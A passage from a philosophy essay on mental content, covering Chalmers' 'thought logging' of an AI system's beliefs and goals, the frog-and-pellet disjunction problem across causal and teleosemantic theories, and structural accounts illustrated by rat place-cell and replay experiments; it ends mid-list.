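Schweizer and Egan would describe an experiment like this in much the same way. But Egan rejects the charge of eliminativism in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, saying that her account gives due weight to both the scientific and the everyday picture of the world.

### A log of what an AI system believes and wants

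David Chalmers wants to interpret AI systems much as we interpret people. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* he argues that we need to know more than which concepts are active inside a system. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. He therefore proposes "thought logging", in which a second system examines the first and keeps a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the goal of making that move.

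Chalmers takes his model from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson, who had posed the problem a year earlier, allowed his interpreter only facts about behaviour. Nobody comes close to knowing every physical fact about a person, but engineers can know nearly everything about an AI system's computations.

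The interpreter in this project discovers content rather than assigning it, so the regress doesn't arise. But Chalmers does assume that facts about a system's computation and surroundings settle what it represents, at least well enough for a useful log. He admits that no theory of how they do so is close to complete, and that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave indeterminacies. He doesn't assume that the system has a mind. He is willing to say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, in a broad sense of "goal" that doesn't require a mind.

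A log of the coin detector based only on its computations would be the same in both countries. Chalmers suggests two ways to handle such cases. The first is to add facts about the environment, which for the detector would include what its owners want. The entry would then be "quarter" in one country and "quarter-balboa" in the other, but the log would be recording derived content. The second is to use descriptions that don't depend on the location, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". The entry would then be something like "the usual coin of this size and weight around here", which would be correct in both countries.

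Goals raise a further difficulty. Chalmers expects any system with beliefs and desires to act, roughly, in ways that would achieve what it wants if its beliefs were true. A chess program that moves its queen to f8 may want to win and believe that the move will win, or it may equally want to lose and believe that the move will lose. Both pairs fit the move, and they fit every other move too if we reverse all the program's other goals and beliefs about winning in the same way. Someone writing a log from behaviour alone couldn't choose between the two pairs without assuming that the program's beliefs were mostly true. Information about the program's internal states could help. If the state that leads it to choose a move usually occurs when the move is a good one, that is a reason to read the state as a judgement that the move will win.

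## A frog's response to flies: causal and functional accounts

Unlike the coin detector, a frog has no designer or user to settle what its internal states mean. If a state of its visual system is about flies, or about anything, that content is original.

Philosophers usually discuss the frog using a case in which someone tosses a lead pellet past it. The frog snaps at the pellet just as it would at a fly. It is hard to find facts that make this a mistake, even though it is natural to call it one.

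### What the optic nerve responds to

The example comes from a classic experiment in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve (*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, 1959). Earlier researchers had mostly shone small spots of light on the retina. Lettvin's group also wanted to show the frog things it might eat or run away from. They put it in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and moved small objects around the inside with a magnet held on the outside.

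The experimenters found four main groups of fibres. One group responds to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another only to moving edges, and a third to dimming. Philosophers are interested in the fourth group, the "convexity detectors", which respond to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. Such a fibre did not respond when a dark square slightly wider than the area it covers moved across that area edge first, but it responded well when a corner came first. It did not respond to changes in the lighting, or to a colour photograph of grass and flowers that the experimenters waved in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

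Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but they also took each fibre to measure whatever quality excites it most. By that rule, a convexity detector measures something like the presence of a small dark moving thing, which need not be a bug. They knew this, since they write that any small moving object will fool a frog, and that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

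Philosophers simplify the biology. They imagine a single state that occurs when a fly passes and makes the tongue dart out, whereas the optic nerve fibres pass their signals on to further cells in the brain. I'll call this imagined state the snap signal. It has at least five candidate contents:

- There is a fly. The pellet then makes the signal false, and so does a beetle.
- There is food. The pellet makes the signal false, but the beetle doesn't.
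- There is a small dark moving thing. The pellet makes the signal true.
- There is a certain pattern on the retina, namely a small dark patch moving across it. The signal is then true even if someone projects the patch into the eye and no object is there.
- There is a fly or a pellet. Again, the pellet makes the signal true.

### Why a simple causal account leaves no room for error

On the simplest causal account, a state represents whatever causes it. Flies cause the snap signal, so it represents flies. But pellets cause it too, so it represents flies or pellets. If a drifting seed sets it off tomorrow, then its content included seeds all along. Anything that might have counted as a mistake becomes part of what the signal represents, so the signal can never be false. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the account gives states contents of the form "A or B" when they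 should represent only A.

The problem also affects thoughts that aren't mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who thinks of his childhood cat when a friend talks about a childhood dog. The friend's talk caused the thought, but the thought isn't about that talk.

The frog is a problem for the view that a state represents only what would cause it under ideal conditions. The view is reasonable when someone mistakes a fox for a cat at dusk, because better light would help, but the frog will snap at the pellet even in perfect light. We could stipulate that ideal conditions exclude pellets, but that assumes that pellets aren't part of the content, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

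The distance problem concerns which link in a causal chain a state represents. A fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image makes cells fire, which produces the snap signal. All of these cause the signal, but the most reliable cause is the retinal pattern or something even closer to the brain, because flies and pellets have their effects only through the retina. An object an eighth of an inch wide seven inches away forms an image about the same size as one twice as wide at twice the distance. The same difficulty arises for people. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object that she could walk over to and sit on, not a pattern of light.

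### Dretske's probability condition

Fred Dretske gave a stricter account of the relation between a state and what it carries information about. A state R carries the information that C if and only if C is the case and

P(C | R) = 1

given certain background conditions. In other words, once R has occurred, it must be certain that C. Dretske's example is a doorbell. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, the ringing carries the information that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels set them off, it no longer does.

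Suppose that at a certain pond, one in every thousand things that set off the snap signal is a pellet and the rest are flies. Because the probability that there is a fly, given the signal, is 0.999 rather than 1, the signal doesn't carry the information that there is a fly, even when there is one. It does carry the information that there is a fly or a pellet, and probably also that a certain pattern is on the retina. But a state that merely carries information, like the oak's rings, can't misrepresent anything.

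Dretske recognised this, and from 1986 he said that a state represents what it has the *function* of carrying information about. This allows for error, but Fodor pointed out that the probability condition causes trouble again. Natural selection can favour a signal for carrying information about flies only if some past signals did carry it. Since the probability has to be 1, there must have been no false alarms during selection, yet the ancestors of today's frogs presumably snapped at a few seeds. Dretske could exclude the seeds by saying that the background conditions didn't hold on those occasions, but it is hard to specify those conditions without relying on what the signal is supposed to mean.

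### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution appeared in *Psychosemantics* in 1987, and he refined it in a 1990 essay, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. In outline, Fodor's condition says that a state represents Fs, even though Gs also cause it, if:

1. Fs reliably cause the state.
2. If Fs didn't cause the state, Gs wouldn't cause it either.
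3. If Gs didn't cause the state, Fs still would.

For example, a cow on a dark night may make someone think there is a horse in the field. Cows have this effect on her only because horses do. If she learned to tell cows from horses in the dark, horses would still make her think of horses. So her thought is about horses, and she is mistaken when a cow causes it.

This works well for the cow but not for the pellet. If frogs had sharper eyes and snapped only at things with wings, flies would cause the snap signal and pellets wouldn't, as clause 3 requires. But clause 2 seems to fail, because sharper eyes could also make a frog ignore things with wings and keep snapping at pellets. Both effects depend on the frog's response to small dark moving things, and the pellet's doesn't depend on the fly's. The condition therefore appears to favour "small dark moving thing" as the signal's content, in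 which case the frog isn't making a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

Fodor's condition may not even favour small dark moving things as what the signal represents. They wouldn't cause the signal if the retinal pattern didn't, whereas the pattern could still cause it if a projector produced the pattern instead of objects. By the same reasoning, the signal represents the pattern. The condition has a better chance with people, who can learn that a horse is nearby by seeing it, hearing it or finding hoofprints, so no single pattern of stimulation is essential. Fodor also restricts his account to thinkers whose perception is intact, and it's hard to explain what "intact" means without saying how their senses are supposed to work.

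### How selection sets a standard

A functional account starts with what the senses are supposed to do. Applied to the frog, it goes roughly like this:

1. Ancestral frogs differed in how their eyes and brains were wired.
2. Frogs whose wiring made them snap at small dark moving things caught more insects and left more descendants.
3. Today's frogs have this wiring partly because it had that effect. So, on the theory of function that most defenders of these accounts prefer, catching insects is what the wiring is for.
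4. So the wiring can fail to do what it is for, like a damaged heart.
5. The signal represents some condition that is connected with the wiring's function, and the signal is false when it occurs and that condition doesn't hold.

The standard in step 4 comes from history, not from anyone's intentions. The adding machine with the worn tooth had no standard independent of its designers and users. The frog's standard isn't a moral one. Because it depends on history, an exact duplicate of a frog that came about by chance would have no states with content, which many people find hard to believe.

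A signal can be false without any malfunction. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its eyes and brain are working just as its ancestors' did, but the target isn't an insect.

Step 5 leaves open which condition the signal represents. Functional theorists disagree about this, and therefore about whether the frog's response to the pellet is a mistake.

### What the tongue needs and what the eye detects

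Ruth Millikan distinguishes the system that produces a signal from the system that uses it, which she calls the consumer. David Papineau illustrates the distinction in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that have three alarm calls. The monkeys climb trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. What each call represents depends on what the response to it is good for, so the leopard call is true when climbing a tree would help the listener survive.

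In the frog, the eye produces the signal, and the mechanisms that control the tongue consume it. To find the signal's content, Millikan considers the past occasions on which snapping helped frogs survive. For the snapping to help in the usual way, the signal had to correspond to food, so food is its content. Light and retinal patterns don't feed a frog, so this account also seems to solve the distance problem. The signal doesn't have to be reliable, because food only had to be there often enough for the response to spread.

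But snapping helped only if the food wasn't infected and no crow was nearby to eat the frog. Critics say that, on Millikan's view, the signal should therefore represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the signal could represent something so specific only if the eye had the function of producing signals that match it, and that nothing reaching the eye carries information about infections or crows. This reply seems weak to me because, if most flies are healthy, a small dark patch on the retina is nearly as good a sign of healthy food as of food. The reply also relies on what the eye can detect, which is the starting point of Karen Neander's account.

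Neander holds that a sensory state represents what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. The frog's eye responds to small, dark, moving things. It doesn't respond to nutritional value, since a pellet of the right size affects it in the same way, and evolution can't have selected the eye for a sensitivity it never had. So the signal means that there is a small, dark, moving thing. Neander adds a second condition to determine whether the signal represents the object or the pattern it produces on the retina. The eye was also selected to respond to retinal patterns, but only as a means of responding to objects and not the reverse, so the signal represents the object.

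On Neander's view, a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't making a mistake, but frogs can still make mistakes. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander also argues that her view fits the science of vision, which holds that we represent the visible surfaces of things before we represent their deeper properties.

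Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how Millikan and Neander differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of snorf, though the kimu may never have seen one and would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Neander can say that the state represents red, which is surely more natural.

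Neander's account applies only to what can cause a sensory state, so it doesn't explain how people can think about tomorrow, which can't cause their thoughts today. Egan explains in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander restricts her account to low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts. Neander still needs to explain how we get from representing small dark things to representing flies.

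Nicholas Shea gives up the division between producers and consumers, which may not exist in brains with many connections. He looks for an outcome that a system can achieve from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and that selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised. He then asks which relations between the system's internal states and the world, whether correlations or structural correspondences, explain how it achieves that outcome. For the frog, the outcome is presumably getting fed, and the correlation between the signal and food at a certain place explains it most directly, so his conditions seem to favour food as the signal's content.

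| Candidate content | Is the pellet a mistake? | Millikan | Neander | Shea (as his conditions seem to apply) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fly | Yes | No, since other insects feed a frog too | No, since the eye isn't sensitive to being a fly as such | Probably not |
| Food | Yes | **Yes** | No, since the eye isn't sensitive to nutrition | **Probably** |
| A small dark moving thing | No | No, since such a thing may not feed a frog | **Yes** | Probably not |
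| A pattern on the retina | No | No, since patterns don't feed a frog | No, since responding to patterns was only a means | Probably not |
| A fly or a pellet | No | No, since pellets never fed a frog | No, since the eye responds to what they have in common | Probably not |

### Bacteria that follow a magnet

Dretske noticed a similar dispute about a much simpler organism. Some ocean bacteria can't survive in oxygen-rich water. They have tiny internal magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it up into oxygen-rich water and die.

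The internal magnets seem to have misled the bacteria about where the safe water is. But we can equally well say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. On that account, the magnets worked perfectly, and the bacteria died because the field no longer pointed towards safe water.

Millikan's approach favours the first description, since the bacteria need oxygen-free water and a magnetic field is no use to them in itself. Neander's approach rules it out, because a lack of oxygen doesn't act on the magnets. A frog's food, by contrast, reflects light into the frog's eye. If the magnets represent anything on Neander's view, it is presumably magnetic north, which they respond to by responding to the local field. The bar magnet would then cause an error about north but not about oxygen.

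Dretske concluded that the bacteria don't provide a clear case of error. Giving them a second way of detecting oxygen, such as a light sensor, wouldn't help, because the state might then represent "magnetic north or dim light". He suggested that determinate content requires an ability to *learn* new ways of detecting the same thing. If an animal can keep learning new signs of food, its state can't represent any fixed list of signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, so the list is eventually complete. Dretske's suggestion also implies that innate perceptual states can't be mistaken, and he later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

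### Flies and "ambient black nuisances"

Fodor thought that no appeal to selection could solve the problem. Suppose that, where frogs live, the flies are exactly the small dark moving things. Then snapping at flies helps a frog exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things. If only our choice of words determines which of the two the frog's wiring is for, we are assigning the content ourselves.

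Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that a mechanism selected for catching flies isn't thereby selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if every fly is an ambient black nuisance and vice versa. In this respect, "selected for" is like "believes that". Knowing that fly-catching is an adaptation isn't enough to determine which of the two it is an adaptation for.

The standard reply is that selection *for* a property depends on what the property causes, so there can be selection for only one of two properties that always occur together. A heart that pumps blood also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping.

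This is a good answer to Fodor's argument as he states it, but it doesn't settle whether the frog's state represents food or small dark moving things. Ancestral frogs' eyes responded to flies because the flies were small, dark and moving, and the frogs survived because the flies were nutritious, so both properties helped cause the selection of the wiring. In Neander's example, a change in an antelope's haemoglobin increases its oxygen uptake, which lets it move to higher ground and reach richer pasture. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. The difficulty would therefore remain even if the two properties didn't always occur together, for instance if half of the small dark things in the pond were seeds.

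Fodor also raised cases in which neither of two properties can occur without the other, such as having three straight sides and having three angles. We can think of one without thinking of the other, but no history of selection could distinguish them. A defender of functional accounts can reply that they are the same property if they have all the same effects, and that our two thoughts differ in their vehicles or in the simpler concepts that make them up. This reply is reasonable for triangles, since one concept involves sides and the other angles.

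Another way to narrow the candidates is to ask what the content is supposed to explain. Shapiro's *Darwin and Disjunction* argues that a representational state counts as a solution to a problem posed by selection only under some descriptions. Foraging theory, which studies how animals search for food, needs those descriptions to state its generalisations. For instance, we might predict that a predator will ignore small prey when larger prey is plentiful, because larger prey yields more energy for the effort. This would be hard to explain if we could say only that the predator represents dark patches.

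But different sciences have different purposes. Foraging theory seems to favour food, while Neander's reading of vision science favours small dark moving things. If the choice of content depends on which science we are doing, we are close to Frances Egan's view that such contents are a gloss. Shapiro could reply that getting enough energy was a real problem for the animal before anyone studied it, but so was picking out small moving objects against a background of grass.

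Other philosophers try to include more of the history in the content. Nicholas Agar suggests that the signal means small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why these properties tend to occur together, so the content would be something like "there's a fly".

### Whether the remaining indeterminacy matters

A third response is to accept that there is no fact about which of the remaining contents the signal has. Daniel Dennett finds this unproblematic. Papineau used to hold that an animal without beliefs and desires has no fully determinate contents, though he has since changed his mind. Bergman also accepts indeterminacy in the frog, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He regards it as fairly harmless, like vagueness, and thinks it explains why philosophers still disagree about the case.

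I think this is the most plausible response. The history of selection gives good reason to rule out the retinal pattern and "a fly or a pellet", and it rules out countless stranger candidates, such as the phases of the moon. That leaves food, small dark moving things and perhaps some combination of the two. The frog's use of the signal doesn't settle which is right, because when feeding it treats everything small, dark and moving as food. If a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at a hand, its signal is false on any of these readings, but there may be no answer to whether the signal is false when a frog snaps at a pellet.

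This doesn't make the signal's content derived. We can describe the frog however we like, but we can't make the signal mean "there is a hand" by deciding that it does. So if functional accounts are right that selection supplies a standard of correctness, the frog is some evidence that a physical state can have original content. The indeterminacy argument against these accounts assumed that a state has exactly one content, and we have little reason to assume that for a signal this simple.

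Selection may also set the wrong standard. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that our experiences might misrepresent the world in the same way every time. Perhaps, for instance, nothing has the colours we see. She argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this. On Millikan's account, for example, a signal must have matched the world on the occasions when it helped our ancestors, so it can't have been false every time. That seems fine for the frog, but it would be odd if a theory of content could show that colours exist.

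The indeterminacy argument is harder to make about human thoughts, because we seem to make distinctions that the frog doesn't. A child who reaches for a fly on the windowsill and finds that it is a raisin stops believing that it's a fly but still believes that it's small and dark. The two beliefs affect her actions differently, and she learned the concepts in different ways, so a functional account has more facts to use than it does for the frog. Those facts may still not be enough to determine content. In a comment on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan said that none of the informational or functional accounts on offer picks out contents as fine-grained and determinate as we usually take them to be. The child's use of "fly" may well exclude raisins without settling whether it applies to every insect that looks like a fly.

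## A rat's map of its surroundings: similarity and homomorphism accounts

A rat that has learned its way around a maze has many states that respond to places, whereas the frog's snap signal is a single state. The relations between the rat's states match relations between the places. According to structural accounts, this match helps determine what the states represent. This idea comes from a much older one, that a representation resembles what it represents.

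### Why resemblance is not enough

Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance has the wrong logical properties to explain representation. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington resembles the Duke as much as he resembles it, but the Duke doesn't represent the portrait. An object also resembles itself perfectly but rarely represents itself. Two cars from the same assembly line are nearly indistinguishable, yet neither is a picture of the other.

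Resemblance can also be accidental. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to form a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant knows nothing of Churchill, and its trail doesn't depict him. Banach, in *Representing, Similarity, and the Storage of Information*, retells this story and adds that resemblance can't single out an individual. If a yellow disc represents the sun only because both are yellow and round, it also represents every other yellow, round thing.

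Brains pose a further problem, since nothing in a rat's head is shaped like a maze. Structural accounts avoid it by comparing relations, such as the distances between dots on a road map and the distances between the towns they stand for.

### Homomorphisms and place cells

Let A be a set of vehicles with a relation R between them, and let B be a set of things in the world with a relation S. A mapping f from A to B is a homomorphism if, for all x and y in A:

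if R(x, y), then S(f(x), f(y))

It is an isomorphism if it also pairs each member of A with exactly one member of B, leaves no member of B out, and preserves the relations in the other direction:

R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y))

The usual example in the rat is a population of cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that matters for memory and navigation. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from 76 units there and reported that eight of them fired when the rat was in a particular part of the test area (Gridchyn, 2018, *Reactivation content is important for consolidation of spatial memory*). Researchers now call these place cells, and can work out where a rat is from the activity of many of them at once, with a median error of 9.8 centimetres in Gridchyn's own recordings.

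Place cells tend to fire together if they respond to nearby places, but not if they respond to distant ones. The timing of their firing therefore corresponds to the arrangement of the places, though the cells' physical arrangement in the hippocampus doesn't. So A is a set of place cells, R is the tendency to fire together, B is a set of places, and S is nearness.

A homomorphism alone is a very weak requirement. If we count every place as near itself, a mapping that sends all the cells to one place is a homomorphism, because it sends any two cells that fire together to nearby places. The example below therefore requires a one-to-one mapping.

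### Four cells on a ring

Suppose a rat runs on a circular track that passes a feeder, a lamp, a nest and a ramp, in that order, before returning to the feeder. The rat has four place cells. Cells 1 and 3 each fire together with cell 2 at some times and with cell 4 at others. Cells 1 and 3 never fire together, and neither do cells 2 and 4.

There are 24 ways to assign the four cells to the four places, one to each. To preserve adjacency, we can assign cell 1 to any of the four places, but cell 2 must then go to one of the two neighbouring places. Cell 3 must go opposite cell 1, and cell 4 takes the remaining place. So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 assignments preserve adjacency.

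| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| feeder | lamp | nest | ramp |
| lamp | nest | ramp | feeder |
| nest | ramp | feeder | lamp |
| ramp | feeder | lamp | nest |
| feeder | ramp | nest | lamp |
| ramp | nest | lamp | feeder |
| nest | lamp | feeder | ramp |
| lamp | feeder | ramp | nest |

The firing pattern fits all eight equally well, which is the kind of symmetry that makes for real indeterminacy.

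Tying a cell to a landmark reduces the number of possible rows. If something ties cell 1 to the feeder, only the first and fifth rows remain. If something also ties cell 2 to the lamp, only the first row remains. Tying cell 3 to the nest instead wouldn't have helped, because the nest is opposite the feeder and both rows already match cell 3 to it.

Most mazes are less symmetrical than this one. If the four gaps between places all had different lengths, and the cells' firing reflected those lengths, only one assignment to the places on this track would preserve the lengths. Similar irregularities made it possible to tell ten digit neurons apart in Lässig's experiment. But a second track with the same gaps in another laboratory would fit the cells just as well.

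### Newman's objection and the permutation arguments

The mathematician Max Newman made a more damaging point in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge, because we can always choose a relation that gives a collection of things any structure we like, provided the collection has the right number of members.

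The ring example shows why. In one of the 16 assignments that failed, cell 1 goes to the feeder, 2 to the nest, 3 to the lamp and 4 to the ramp. It failed because cells 1 and 2 fire together, but the feeder and the nest are on opposite sides of the track. Suppose we define a new relation, "linked", that holds between feeder and nest, nest and lamp, lamp and ramp, and ramp and feeder. The assignment preserves this relation. There are three ways to join four places into a ring, and each fits eight assignments, so each of the 24 preserves one of them. The same is true of any four objects, such as a teaspoon, the Moon, a hat and the rat itself, if we define "linked" accordingly.

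Banach makes a similar complaint about compact discs. The pattern on a disc matches a song only relative to the player that turns the pattern into the song, and a different player could turn the same pattern into a different song.

The obvious answer to Newman is to allow only real relations, as David Lewis does with his natural properties. Adjacency qualifies because it affects how a rat gets around, but "linked" doesn't, because it is only a list of pairs. This restriction rules out the teaspoon and the Moon and brings the number of possible assignments to places back down to eight. It still leaves some rival domains, such as the four seasons, which also follow one another in a ring.

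W. V. Quine and Putnam used the same freedom to argue that the truth of sentences doesn't determine what their words refer to. Let π be a permutation, which here moves each place one step around the track. We then reinterpret a language in two steps:

1. If a name used to refer to x, it now refers to π(x).
2. If a predicate used to apply to x, it now applies to π(x).

Suppose the nest is quiet and the other places aren't. After the change, "the nest" refers to the ramp, and "quiet" applies only to the ramp, so "the nest is quiet" is still true. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. Putnam extended the trick to possible circumstances by constructing an interpretation on which "cat" sometimes refers to cherries, but "a cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

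One can object that cats cause our uses of "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. Lewis replied that causation itself, rather than a sentence about it, is supposed to connect words with things. Lewis's argument seems more convincing, and it is even stronger for the rat, which has no theory of causation to reinterpret.

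### Which correspondences count

Isaac (2013), in *Objective Similarity and Mental Representation*, proposes that we consider only homomorphisms that causal processes have produced. This restriction is meant to keep similarity from being trivial and to give representation a direction, since the Duke's face helped to produce the portrait and not the reverse. It excludes the ant's trail because Churchill played no part in producing it.

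On the ring, each place makes one cell fire, and the layout of the track explains why cells for neighbouring places fire together. These causal facts select the first row of the table and exclude the other 23 assignments, as well as the seasons and the teaspoon. But the link between each place and its cell would have selected the first row even if the cells had fired together at random, so it isn't clear that the homomorphism helps to select it. The restriction also seems too permissive on its own, because a causal process makes the order of an oak's rings match the order of the years, and the rings can't misrepresent anything.

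Nicholas Shea asks instead what the system does with the correspondence. In his account, a system exploits a structural correspondence if its processing is sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and if the matching relation in the world matters to the system, given its functions. Those functions come from selection, learning or survival, as they do in his treatment of the frog.

In one example, he supposes that the monkeys with three alarm calls use higher-pitched calls for taller predators. The pitches then preserve the order of the heights, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare pitches, so they don't exploit this correspondence.

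Suppose, by contrast, that our rat is at the feeder and wants to reach the ramp. Activity in its brain spreads from cell 1 to the cells that usually fire with it, reaching cell 4 in one step in one direction and three in the other. The rat sets off in the direction that took fewer steps. Its processing is sensitive to which cells fire together, and it gets to the ramp quickly because that relation matches adjacency on the track. The order of the seasons does not help explain its success. But the number of steps from cell 1 to cell 4 is the same under all eight assignments. The first row is favoured because cell 1 is active when the rat is at the feeder and because choosing cell 4 as the goal takes the rat to the ramp.

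C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King similarly describe a representation as a functioning homomorphism in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). They emphasise computation, so operations on the vehicles have to mirror relations in the world, and the results have to guide behaviour. If the rat's brain counts two steps from cell 1 to cell 3, and the rat then runs past two gaps to reach the nest, the counting mirrors the adding up of distances. Again, the count is the same under all eight assignments, so the rat's behaviour has to determine which one is correct.

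Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, make the strongest claim, that structural similarity causes success. They rely on James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity between the map and the maze, and Y is how well the rat finds its way.

To test this on the ring, we could keep each cell tied to its place but change which cells fire together, so that cells 1 and 2 each fire with cells 3 and 4. The map now puts the feeder next to the nest and the lamp next to the ramp, and only two of the four adjacencies are right. The rat should then make more mistakes, and restoring one of the missing adjacencies should reduce them.

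Although we changed only the rat's brain, its success also depends on how well the map matches the track. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the state of the brain explains what the rat *does*, but not whether it succeeds. If we rebuilt the track so that the feeder really was next to the nest, the rat would succeed with the altered map. They add that more similarity isn't always better, because a map that included every detail would be too demanding to use.

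This is a good reply, but "similarity" has to mean similarity under a particular assignment. Suppose the place where each cell fires shifts overnight by one position, so that cell 1 now fires at the lamp, while the rat still stores the location of its food as "cell 1". The pattern of firing matches the track as well as before, but the rat will look for food at the lamp. Structure doesn't explain this mistake, so it doesn't settle which assignment is right. Something else has to tie the cells to places, and each of these proposals relies on causes or use to do it.

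### Whether rats use the map when they are somewhere else

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think that a map also differs from a detector because it can be used for places that are not currently affecting its user. Someone who knows a route by heart can turn left at the church and right at the second crossing, with each step controlled by what she encounters in the town. Someone who follows satellite navigation acts on what is stored in the device, and a person can use a map to plan a journey to a city she has never visited. If place cells form a map, the rat should be able to use them in this way too.

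When a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells often fire again in rapid sequences that correspond to routes through the maze. Neuroscientists call this replay. Much of it occurs during sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast oscillation in the hippocampus that last less than a tenth of a second.

Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit*, disrupted the replay of one memory but not another. Their rats learned where food was hidden on two boards full of holes and then rested for four hours. During the rest, a program examined each burst of neural activity and decided within milliseconds which board the rat was replaying. If it was board A, a flash of light disrupted the burst. Gridchyn could check the program's accuracy only on data from waking rats, for which he knew the right answer, and not during sleep.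 He reports that on the waking data it identified the board correctly 97.5% of the time at the confidence level he used.

After the rest, the rats had trouble finding the food on board A but not on board B. The comparison with board B makes the experiment convincing, since any general harm from the light or from poor sleep should have affected both memories. IST Austria's *The librarian of memory* (2020) reports that the cells that had marked the food's location on board A were silent when the rats searched there, but the same cells became active again once the rats relearned the task. Jozsef Csicsvari, who led the research, concludes that replay is needed to find the right map again, not to store it.

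So activity belonging to a particular map matters while the rat is away from the place. But this isn't quite the experiment Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined, because the map of board A seems to have survived, and nobody distorted it by a chosen amount to see whether the rats' performance fell in proportion.

Joshi and colleagues, in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, came closer, though they intervened while the rats were running. They used light to activate certain neurons at one phase of a slow rhythm in the hippocampus. Each place cell kept firing in its usual place, but the fine timing between cells broke down. The rats became worse at learning the harder part of a task on a W-shaped maze, while replay at rest continued. This is evidence that relations between the cells matter beyond what each cell responds to. But fine timing is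 different from the map's overall pattern of nearness, and the task involved learning an alternation rule, not planning a route.

Other experiments suggest that rats can manage some tasks without consulting the map in advance. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) trained five rats on an eight-arm maze. In each trial, the rats collected food from four arms and then had to visit only the other four. In one third of the trials, electrical stimulation interrupted ripples as they occurred. The rats completed 68% of those trials without an error, compared with 73% when the stimulation came slightly too late to interrupt the ripple and 72% when there was no stimulation. The differences were not significant. In a second task, other rats learned four new baited arms each day. They needed about 4.4 visits to collect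 the four rewards whether or not the stimulation disrupted their ripples. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) makes the stronger claim stated in its title.

These results count against the idea that a rat has to replay a route before taking it. They are weaker evidence against replay in general, because Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay can happen without ripples, so interrupting the ripples may leave some replay intact.

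Two further studies tested whether rats can activate the map on purpose. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) had rats run about 120 trials in a virtual arena while a program learned to read their location from their place cells. The program then moved the rats through the arena using only the activity of these cells, so running no longer had any effect. The rats reached their goals by producing the activity that went with other places, and in a second task they moved an object to a goal the same way while staying where they were. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, rewarded rats for activating the representation of a distant place that the experimenters had chosen. The rats got no cue, but learned to activate it more often. Loren Frank, the senior author, told PsyPost that he had expected this to happen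 during ripples, but it didn't (*Scientists unlock the hidden workings of memory using neurofeedback in rats*).

In both studies the experimenters created the link between brain activity and reward, so neither shows that rats plan like this in ordinary life. But Lai's program learned which activity went with which place while the rats were running, and the same assignment still worked when they were not at those places. This is hard to explain if a place cell only reacts to the rat's current surroundings.

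### Whether a thermostat has a map too

Marco Facchin doubts that any of this makes a state a representation. His target is an account by Paweł Gładziejewski on which a vehicle is a structural representation if it meets four conditions:

1. It is structurally similar to its target.
2. A system exploits that similarity to guide its actions towards the target.
3. It can do so when cut off from the target.
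4. The system can detect the vehicle's errors.

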